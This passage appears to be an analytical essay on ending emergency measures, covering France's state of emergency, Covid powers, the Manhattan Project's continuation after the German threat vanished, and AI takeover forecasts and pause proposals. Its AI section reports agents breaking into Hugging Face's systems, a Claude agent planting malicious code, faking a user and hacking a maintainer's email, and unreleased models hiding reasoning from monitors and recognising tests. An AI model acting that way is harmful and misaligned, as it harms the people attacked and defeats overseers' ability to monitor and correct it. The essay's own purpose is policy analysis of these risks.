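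France's state of emergency is a useful test of Ackerman's escalator, which would require a larger majority for each extension, though France had no such rule. Five of the six extensions won more than 85% of the votes cast in the Assembly, enough for his highest threshold. Only the May 2016 extension might have failed, with the approval of about 70% of those voting, who numbered fewer than 70 of the 577 deputies. If it had, the Nice attack would almost certainly have brought the emergency back two months later. Deputies might have bargained harder if a minority could have blocked an extension, but a rising majority restrains a government only if opposition members are willing to vote no.

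The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that put milder versions of its main powers into the ordinary legal code. For example, searches now needed a judge's approval. Parliament set those powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021.

Covid-19 powers ended more cleanly. British MPs twice voted by large majorities to keep the Coronavirus Act going, and its two-year limit ended most of what remained. Ministers could have extended individual powers for six months, but did so for only a few. They had already dropped some, including police powers to detain people who might be infectious. By early 2021, prosecutors had reviewed the charges under those powers and found that every one was wrong. But most of the lockdown rules were made under a 1984 public health law instead, and that law is still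 available for the next epidemic.

The US Congress voted in 2023 to end the national emergency over Covid-19, by 229 to 197 in the House and 68 to 23 in the Senate. Congress had never before ended an emergency this way under the 1976 National Emergencies Act. President Joe Biden opposed the resolution but signed it on 10 April, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

### Why some powers ended

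Whether an emergency power expired depended most clearly on who had to renew it. Powers that a president could renew alone almost never expired. Legislatures usually voted for renewal too, but each vote could fail, and Congress sometimes used the deadline to tighten the rules.

New information also affected whether powers were renewed. The US bulk collection of phone records survived the deadlines before Snowden's disclosures and ended at the first major deadline after them. In France, monitors reported doubts, but new attacks outweighed those doubts. A review is therefore most useful if it must publish its findings shortly before the vote, with figures on what the power achieved.

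Lockdowns burdened nearly every voter, and anyone could see infections and deaths fall. Emergency surveillance and house arrest mostly affected foreigners or a minority, and a terrorist threat has no obvious end. These differences may do more than the wording of any clause to explain why some powers ended. It is hard to tell from so few cases, because the powers that ended tended to have several features at once that made them easier to end.

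Some emergency powers also ended less completely than they seemed to. France ended its state of emergency once it had permanent replacements for those powers, and Britain could let the Coronavirus Act expire because it kept the older law. Anyone drafting a limit should ask which other powers officials could use after the date passes, and require a separate vote on each power so that legislators don't have to approve the rest to keep a useful one.

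A dispute over an unrelated issue can also cause a power to expire while it is still needed. A clause like the one in Section 702, which keeps existing orders in force for up to a year, makes such a lapse less dangerous and gives legislators time to correct it, but it also removes much of the pressure to reach an agreement.

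## Has the threat gone? The German bomb and the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project had no sunset clause, and nobody had the job of deciding what should happen if its original purpose disappeared. Roosevelt's government began it because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 the people in charge had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but work continued at full speed. The first test came ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and three weeks later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan, which posed no nuclear threat.

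### Why the fear was reasonable

In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn, working in Berlin, discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If the splitting also released enough neutrons, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret. In 1939 he tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work secret too, but a French team published the crucial measurement that April, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Germany soon banned uranium exports, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

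That August, Szilard and two other Hungarian émigrés persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt. It warned that Germany might already be working on a bomb that, carried into a port by boat, could destroy the port and the area around it. In *FDR and the bomb* (2016), the historian Alex Wellerstein quotes the adviser who discussed the matter with Roosevelt. Roosevelt and the adviser agreed that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up".

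Events in 1940 made the danger look worse. German armies captured a large stock of uranium in Belgium, a cyclotron (a machine for nuclear research) in Paris, and the world's largest heavy-water plant in Norway. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can slow the neutrons in a reactor, and the reactor can then make plutonium for bombs. The Nobel-winning physicist Werner Heisenberg was working on reactors in Berlin.

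Despite the alarm, the Americans started slowly. Roosevelt's first committee had little money, and its head filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. Roosevelt approved a larger research effort in late 1941 and full-scale production in June 1942.

That same month Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, and that the alarm also helped his case for speeding up his own programme. Compton was estimating what Germany could do, as American analysts later did in the missile gap. His estimate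 was a fair worst case, because German scientists were able and had started early, but nobody had checked whether Germany was trying to build a bomb.

### What Germany did

The German Army's weapons office took over uranium research when the war began and gathered a group of physicists known as the Uranium Club. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the government ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army then handed the uranium work back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the munitions minister, concluded that there was no point in trying to build an atomic bomb, and backed the V-2 rocket instead. By estimates that Popp and colleagues use, Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the rocket, 200 times the 10 million it spent on uranium.

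Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs, and Germany would have had to build enormous plants within range of Allied bombers to separate it. Wellerstein (2016), *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, treats the German decision as normal and the American one as the anomaly, since several countries did research but only the United States went on to full production. Wellerstein adds that the Germans lacked the fear of an enemy bomb that drove the Allies. Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, writes that German physicists, above all Heisenberg, did worry increasingly about an American bomb. If so, their worry did not persuade the officials who controlled funding.

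Popp and colleagues argue that Germany had no bomb programme to cancel, partly on the evidence of the German Army's review of February 1942. The review's opening and closing pages praised plutonium as a possible explosive, but its technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret reports, showed no work on it. Germany also had nothing like the memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote within a few days in the spring of 1940. The memorandum explained how a uranium bomb would work, and officials could act on it.

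Wellerstein thinks the Germans understood more than that. In 1942 the Army's weapons office estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which was about right. The dispute affects how easily the threat could have returned, because a change of priorities could have started a real effort if officials already had the basic idea. But Popp and colleagues think an effort had to start by mid-1940, so one that began in 1942 would have come too late. Some of the physicists claimed after the war that they had never wanted to build a bomb, but Wellerstein reports that few historians believe them, because there is no wartime evidence of sabotage and they seem to have worked hard.

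### Who learned what, and when

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was giving up on one. In Britain, Peierls had already noticed from German scientific journals that well-known physicists were still publishing on other subjects, which suggested that Germany had no crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs surveyed the previous six months of papers and found little to alarm them. Soviet scientists later drew the same conclusion because Heisenberg had found time to publish a book on cosmic rays.

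Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports that by the summer of 1942 a Norwegian at the heavy-water plant had told the British that shipments were going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. The article suggests that sharing this news might have prevented the atomic age, but that claim goes too far. Shipments to two small customers showed that German work was still experimental, but not what Germany would do next, and Roosevelt had already approved full-scale production.

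By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Its sources included Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist at a German scientific publisher. The British could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the industry a bomb would require. They told the Americans. In January 1944 General Groves agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but wrote that while definite possibilities to the contrary remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". The reports that Germany had enough uranium, and the early interest of its scientists, still had to be explained.

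Groves had a point that negative evidence was weak. In March 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, read a German paper that seemed to show how far behind the Germans were, and he warned that it might be a deception. But by then the Americans knew from experience what a bomb required. At its peak their project employed about 125,000 people, and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used nearly 1% of the country's electricity. A German plutonium project could have been smaller, and Groves feared that it might use forced labour and ignore safety, but it would still have been hard to hide.

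Suppose an official thought there was a 20% chance of a serious German bomb project, and an 80% chance that the British would have seen signs of it if it existed. When they saw none, the estimate should have fallen to about 5%. With Hitler as the enemy, 5% was probably still enough to justify continuing, but not without any discussion of costs, pace or purpose. Groves's standard required more certainty than any such estimate could give, and nobody could meet it without occupying Germany.

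Groves had set up the Alsos mission in the autumn of 1943 to investigate the German bomb project. Its soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies, first into Italy, where two physicists told them that a German bomb would have taken at least ten years, according to the Nuclear Museum. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of German physicists, as Big Think describes. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. He still wanted confirmation, and Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when Allied troops seized most of Germany's uranium and its leading atomic scientists.

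| Date | What the Allies knew about Germany | What the Americans were doing |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Very little; Compton feared German bombs in 1943 | Roosevelt approved full-scale production |
| Mid-1943 | Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told him that the Germans might still be ahead | Building plants in Tennessee and Washington state |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence saw no serious programme | Adapting the B-29 bomber to carry the weapon |
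| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, described the race to members of Congress in the past tense | Employing close to the peak of 125,000 people |
| November 1944 | The Strasbourg papers showed that Germany was still at the research stage | Running the first large plutonium reactor |
| April 1945 | Alsos had found no bomb | Preparing to attack Japan |

### From Germany to Japan

Planners were considering Japan as a target long before they stopped worrying about Germany. On 5 May 1943 the committee that oversaw the project discussed where to use the first bomb. Most members favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. They reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from it.

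The scientists did not know this. In *"Always" the Target?*, Makhijani (1995) describes showing the record to Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Bethe was amazed, and said that he and his colleagues had thought Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Groves wrote to Stimson in April 1945 that the target "was always expected to be Japan", which overstates how settled the matter was. In August 1943 the oversight committee was still warning that Germany might get a bomb first if the war dragged on. The choice of the B-29, which the United States never meant to use in Europe, is only weak evidence that Japan was the target, because the head of the air force also insisted on an American plane.

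Roosevelt does not seem to have ruled out using the bomb on Germany. In September 1944 he and Winston Churchill agreed that it might "perhaps, after mature consideration", be used against Japan. But in late December, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, he asked Groves about using it on Germany. In Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves recalled assuring him that it could be done, but in Wellerstein's version of his recollections, he told Roosevelt that the bomb would not be ready until the summer.

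The kind of target also changed. According to Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'*, early discussions in Washington concerned military targets, and the assumption that the bomb would mainly hit cities apparently arose at Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944. The aim also shifted from deterring a country that might have its own bomb to attacking one that did not. Bush tried to tell Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind, but thought he had failed to get the idea across.

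### Why the work went on

The United States was still at war with Japan, and many officials expected the bomb to shorten that war and save American lives, which was a serious reason to finish it regardless of Germany. Some also had the Soviet Union in mind. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled hearing Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Russians. Historians still disagree about how much thinking about the Soviet Union influenced the use of the bomb.

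Officials also had financial and political reasons to continue the project. Members of Congress were asking about enormous sums they could not trace, and in 1944 the War Department refused to let a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman investigate. A department official, Jack Madigan, joked that if the project succeeded there would be no investigation, and if it failed Congress would investigate nothing else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". Stopping because Germany had no bomb would have looked like failure, because the government would have had nothing to show for its money.

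Because of secrecy, most of the people who might have objected did not know enough to do so. Groves divided the work so that scientists heard little about plans for the bomb, and he used their fear of Germany to motivate them. Rotblat left in December 1944 because, once the race with Germany had proved imaginary, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Security officials did not let him discuss his reasons with his colleagues. He was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on those grounds, although his biographer suggests that other factors may have contributed. Rotblat thought that many of the others stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and that most were content to let somebody else decide how to use it.

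On 22 September 1944, Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use the bomb on Japan or only test it at home and threaten to use it. Bush answered that the question deserved very careful discussion but could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. Wellerstein found that neither Roosevelt nor Truman ever held that discussion.

Scientists did not object as a group until after Germany had surrendered. In June 1945 a committee led by James Franck, a refugee from Germany, at the Chicago laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan. Four leading physicists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer and Compton, replied that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. The Department of Energy recounts that on 21 June the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, confirmed that the United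 States should use the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings.

In July, Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been given detailed surrender terms and refused them. They wrote that they had begun the work as a defence against Germany. The petition went through Groves's office, and Truman seems never to have seen it. Neither the Franck Report nor the petition asked for the work to stop. By then the plants existed, the bomb was almost ready, and only its use was still in question.

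### Two judgements

One view is that the project was a sound precaution on the evidence of 1941. Nobody in London or Washington knew how far the German programme had advanced, and a German monopoly on atomic bombs might have decided the war. Even a small chance of that could justify the project, which cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war.

This view assumes that an American bomb would have reduced the danger. It could not have stopped Germany from building its own, and the oversight committee admitted in August 1943 that the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could strike back. The project offered a means of retaliation, and perhaps deterrence. Bombing and sabotaging the Norwegian heavy-water plant attacked the threat directly and cost much less, although the Allies could sensibly do both.

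The view also assumes that somebody would soon have built a bomb anyway, so starting early did little extra harm. There is some support for this, since the basic physics was public, British scientists had shown by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet Union restarted its own programme in 1943.

The opposite view is that the project brought nuclear weapons forward for a race that did not exist. The two bombs dropped on Japan killed well over 100,000 people, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949 with the help of spies inside the project. People who hold this view assume that without the project the bomb would have come much later, perhaps in the mid-1950s, because a peacetime Congress might not have paid for such a speculative weapon. Stalin would have been dead by then, and the great powers might have found it easier to agree on controls.

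Some delay to the bomb seems very likely, because even with the highest priority in the wartime economy the Americans only just finished before the war ended. A delay of ten years is much harder to defend, given how quickly the wartime allies fell out. It is also unclear whether a later bomb would have been safer, because two hostile powers might have developed it at the same time, without the example of Hiroshima to frighten them. The argument also has to account for the war with Japan, which would have ended in some other way, and historians dispute how soon and with how many deaths.

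The two judgements partly concern different decisions. Starting in 1942 was reasonable on the evidence available then, even though the Germans turned out not to be trying to build a bomb. Continuing after November 1944 needed a separate justification. The war with Japan offered one, but nobody had to set it out and defend it.

Stopping at that point would probably have changed less than critics think. The plants were running and the knowledge existed, so the United States or another country could have built a bomb within a few years. A halt at the end of 1943 would have made much more difference, but the evidence about Germany was weaker then. This is common with large projects, because by the time people are sure the danger has gone, most of the money is spent and most of the harm is hard to prevent.

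### Deciding in advance what would end it

The remedy is to look for evidence earlier. In a June 1942 memo, Compton called for more intelligence on Germany as well as faster work on the bomb, but Groves did not appoint a group to gather it until late 1943. A serious search in 1942 would have cost almost nothing compared with the bomb plants, and much of the useful evidence was in scientific journals that anyone could read.

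Before a drastic measure starts, the people proposing it should therefore write down what evidence would end it and who must look for that evidence. In June 1942, Roosevelt's advisers could have listed what a German bomb project would need: very large plants, uranium and heavy water in industrial quantities, and leading physicists who had stopped publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov used that last sign in 1942, when he noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and correctly concluded that the work was secret. The advisers could then have set a date, such as the end of 1943, for the president to decide again if nobody had found these things.

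The condition for stopping has to be one that evidence can meet. If work continues until nobody can imagine a hidden programme, it will never stop. A better rule would name a probability, or a list of findings, that is enough to end the work. An enemy who learned of the list might try to fake the findings, so it may have to stay secret, but somebody outside the project should hold a copy.

Whoever checks whether a threat remains should not also run the response to it. Alsos did its job well, but Groves had created it and received its findings, and he had the most to lose if the project ended. An independent group reporting to the president might have reached the same conclusions about Germany, but Groves could not have set the standard of proof alone.

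A change of purpose should also count as a new measure that needs its own decision. The Manhattan Project would have needed one as early as May 1943, when its oversight committee first favoured a Japanese target. This also matters for the people doing the work, many of whom had joined only because of Germany and might have chosen differently if they had known of the change.

Such a rule would probably not have stopped the Manhattan Project, since the war with Japan gave Roosevelt a strong reason to continue. But it would have required him to hold the discussion that Bush persuaded him to postpone, with at least ten months left to consider a demonstration, a warning or a different target.

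## AI catastrophe forecasts and measures short of force

Unlike the Manhattan Project scientists, who feared what an enemy might build, many of the people now warning of an AI catastrophe fear what they or their colleagues are building. They expect companies to produce systems that pursue their own goals and that nobody can stop, and some want the work slowed or halted.

### How firm are the forecasts?

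Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on people's ratings of its answers, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would run the world in pursuit of their own goals, and that a US president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano thinks the chance of such a takeover is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

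A week later he put the risk for the next year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought that, without a slowdown, superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time. He had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

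The 50% estimate assumes that nobody slows AI development, and Christiano hopes that governments will. Quoting the figure without that condition repeats the mistake that senators made with estimates of Soviet missiles. This is already happening. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, Christiano predicts that AI will probably kill most of us. In the passages that Wells quotes, Christiano called many deaths "reasonably likely" if there is a takeover. He also called an AI accident the most likely cause of death for most of his audience, but the most likely cause can still be improbable.

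*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, reports a much slower forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a middle date of 2050 if that happened. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, had a middle date of 2047. The institute defined such AI as a product on sale that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. This forecast is also conditional. Allowing for the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100, such AI becomes more likely than not some years after 2050.

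The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because a takeover would not require AI that is cheap, for sale or good at every office job, and AI that met the institute's definition might never attempt one. But anyone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year can hardly expect AI that outperforms most professionals to take until 2050.

The recent record favours the faster dates. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR, a research group that tests AI, measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) has held up less well. It argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that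 AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time. Sixteen months later an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The article accepted that building general AI before learning how to control it would be extremely risky, so its reassurance depended on such AI being far off.

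Still, accurate forecasts of how fast AI improves don't show that forecasts of takeover are accurate, because those have no record to check. Forecasters also revise their dates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two forecasters known for short timelines, pushed theirs back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts the wider debate into three views: that AI is overhyped, that it is a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and that it may become an autonomous power. People tend to pick a historical comparison that fits their view, such as a financial bubble, electrification or the atomic bomb. Each comparison suggests a different policy, so the choice of comparison needs as much defence as the forecast.

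### Who is giving the warnings?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the new models could be released safely. According to the sources, these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. AFP (2026) had reported in September that workers who warned of threats to human life had resigned from major AI companies.

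Unlike the American analysts of Iraq's weapons, these sources have worked with the technology they fear. Most of them probably also stand to lose money if their employers slow down. But outsiders can't check what they saw, and two dozen people at two companies may be describing the same few test results. The RAND analysts also had secret figures and a sense of mission, and their figures were wrong. The companies' replies help a little because they did not dismiss the fears. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

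Official warnings also come from overlapping groups of people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Each draws on dozens of other experts, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between bodies with no members in common.

### What tests can and cannot show

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February, they judged from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this to happen.

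That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, found that the incident combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a goal the agents' makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel also blamed ordinary lapses in cybersecurity, which are much easier to fix. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

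Christiano also told his Toronto audience about a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site, created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it, and hacked the maintainer's email.

Testers can measure what AI is able to do, and can catch it cheating or deceiving, but they can't measure whether it would take control if it could. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight worrying properties on whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory.

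| Property | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception, cheating for reward, self-preservation, persuasion, agency, learning the wrong goal | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative; two studies point opposite ways |
| Knowing its own situation | Weakly implausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Two of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023, so they had no obvious reason to play the evidence down. The team also expected its sample to lean towards striking results, because those attract attention. But the studies covered models only up to mid-2025, before the Hugging Face break-in, and a realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be too dangerous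 for a responsible researcher to run.

AI models are also recognising more often when they are being tested. This could lead evaluators into General DeWitt's mistake. If they take misbehaviour as a sign that a model is dangerous, and good behaviour as a sign that it is clever enough to hide the danger, no result can count in its favour. They can avoid this by estimating how much more likely a safe model is to pass than a dangerous one. If dangerous models would usually pass too, a pass is only weak evidence of safety. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, safe models pass 90% of the time, and dangerous models recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the estimated chance of danger only to 18%. If dangerous models passed just 10% of the time, a pass would lower it to about 3%.

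Even a sound measurement may not settle the argument. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI could automate AI research, and they still disagreed significantly about what such measurements imply.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

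Any decision to wait for a test has this form, but waiting carried little risk in Iraq because the country was years from a bomb even by the agencies' mistaken estimate. AI gets more capable while it is being inspected, and there might be no decisive evidence of the danger until the disaster happens.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should expect less mature evidence for loss of control than for simpler risks. That is reasonable, but the Bush administration also argued that a new kind of danger justified a lower standard of proof. As a safeguard, regulators should keep asking what would count against the claim. The Federation of American Scientists suggests also asking whether the evidence will come in time to change course, and whether anyone can get it sooner.

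The possible danger from AI is much easier to find and inspect than Iraq's suspected weapons or the Soviet missiles behind the supposed missile gap, because it sits in the data centres of known companies, several of which say they want outside scrutiny. A government could put inspectors there for very little money compared with the cost of a halt. Most of the burden of restrictions would also fall on the companies whose agents broke out of their test environments. A halt would also harm others, including patients who might have benefited from faster medical research.

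### Three lessons from history

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in 2022 that the atomic bomb and the missile gap were both races against opponents who were not racing. He feared that clever, well-meaning people would persuade the United States to *sprint*, meaning to launch a government crash programme to build advanced AI before China. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak year, when it took about 0.4% of national income, would have cost about $84 billion a year when he wrote. He advised checking that the race is real, being wary of secrecy, and reminding scientists that no sprint can succeed without them.

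The advice to check whether rivals are racing is sound and easy to follow. Belfield suggested watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where computing power is going and what rivals are spending, much as Peierls read German physics journals in 1942. But the companies are racing each other, whatever China is doing. And a rival that is not racing can catch up by theft, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Christiano says "extremely unsophisticated actors" have recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He therefore wants more secrecy about methods. That would make Belfield's advice harder to follow, though a company can guard its methods and still publish its safety results.

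Belfield also noticed that RAND in the 1950s resembled the community of people worried about AI, and that both had young staff who didn't expect to collect a pension. He took the resemblance as a warning against believing in a race too easily, but it applies equally to believing in an AI takeover.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares a possible AI disaster to the attacks of September 2001. Those attacks gave power to a faction that already wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, although Iraq had nothing to do with them. Shlegeris expects that an AI disaster well short of extinction could also give power to a faction that already has a plan, possibly the people most worried about AI takeover, and that the plan might be bad or badly carried out.

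This fits the history of the PATRIOT Act as well as Iraq. It is less clear that every shock has this effect. Shlegeris points out that Covid-19 produced no comparable drive against worse pandemics. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face break-in, which killed nobody. By early December, however, Congress had passed none of the main bills to regulate the most advanced AI. The practical lesson is to argue about the plans, including their limits, before a shock that kills people.

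Ord thinks the history of the atomic bomb can inform our thinking about AI, but warns against assuming AI will follow the same course. He expected two large differences. AI is not a weapon, so there might be no arms race, and companies might lead instead of governments. His prediction about companies has held up better than his prediction about an arms race.

The early history of nuclear weapons is relevant to proposals to slow AI down. Once the discovery of fission became public, three other physicists independently thought of the chain reaction that Leo Szilard had kept secret, within about a week. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but lower-grade ore was too common for that control to last. If AI is similar, keeping a method secret or controlling the supply of advanced chips will delay AI development, perhaps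 by a few years, and any plan that relies on such a delay needs a use for that time.

### Pauses, requests and bills

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, Reuters reported, it fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. This was a good drastic measure because it rested on evidence about that particular model, harmed few people and was easy to reverse. OpenAI released a later model in November. But the company wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and General Groves had similar control over the evidence about Germany.

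Holding back a release also deals with only part of the danger. It keeps a model from criminals and careless users, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Christiano goes further and wants companies to stop improving their training methods until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, he argues, if a company later slowed down for safety, a thief might use its methods to get ahead. This pause has a stated purpose and a condition for ending it, which the Manhattan Project lacked. It also makes sense to people who doubt the takeover forecast, because they don't want the methods stolen either. Christiano admits that few share his view, though he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone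 at the two companies agreed with him.

The US government has used informal requests to limit access to AI models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities, then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it. The delay was short and tied to a test, and the public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating such models, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials are applying a standard or improvising.

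According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California already requires developers to identify and report incidents involving loss of control, and the European Union's code of practice tells companies to assess the risk. Rules like these mainly produce information, so they are worth having even if the chance of catastrophe is small.

The bills before Congress would do more. In December 2026, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three that would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would do so without setting binding federal safety standards for companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Christiano is right about the next three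 years, half of that time would pass before they began.

### What a test of imminence costs

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has said it will rewrite some of the bill's wording on state laws.

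This strict test is close to the *Caroline* test, which suits dangers that give visible warning, such as an army at a border. An example with invented figures shows the harm it might allow. Suppose that an AI takeover would do 1,000 units of harm, and that pausing for a year would do 20 units and avert 30% of that year's danger. The pause would go ahead under a loose test but not under a strict one, which the government couldn't meet.

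| | Chance of takeover that year is 10% | Chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Strict test, no pause | 100 | 10 |
| Loose test, pause | 90 | 27 |

The strict test loses 10 units if Christiano's 10% is right, and the loose test loses 17 if the true figure is 1%. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of takeover exceeds 6.7%, so the decision depends on whether the risk is, in his words, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". An official who thinks the risk is either 10% or 1% should favour the pause only if at least 63% sure that it is 10%.

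But whether a pause is justified depends as much on its effects as on the forecast. If the pause did 5 units of harm, it would be worthwhile at any chance of catastrophe above 1.7%. If rival developers carried on, so that the pause averted only 10% of the danger, the threshold would be 20%, and Christiano's estimate for the year would be too low to justify it.

Another weakness of the strict test is that it requires evidence that may not exist until it is too late. In *Korematsu* the government held the secrets and chose which of them the judges saw. With AI, the company holds the secrets, so the government would have to prove its case with whatever evidence it could get.

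A loose test, such as "this model could do great harm at some point", creates a different danger. Every advanced model would meet it, as several hostile countries would have in 2002. A president with emergency power under such a test could use it against a company for political reasons, and judging by the record of national emergencies, presidents would probably keep renewing it.

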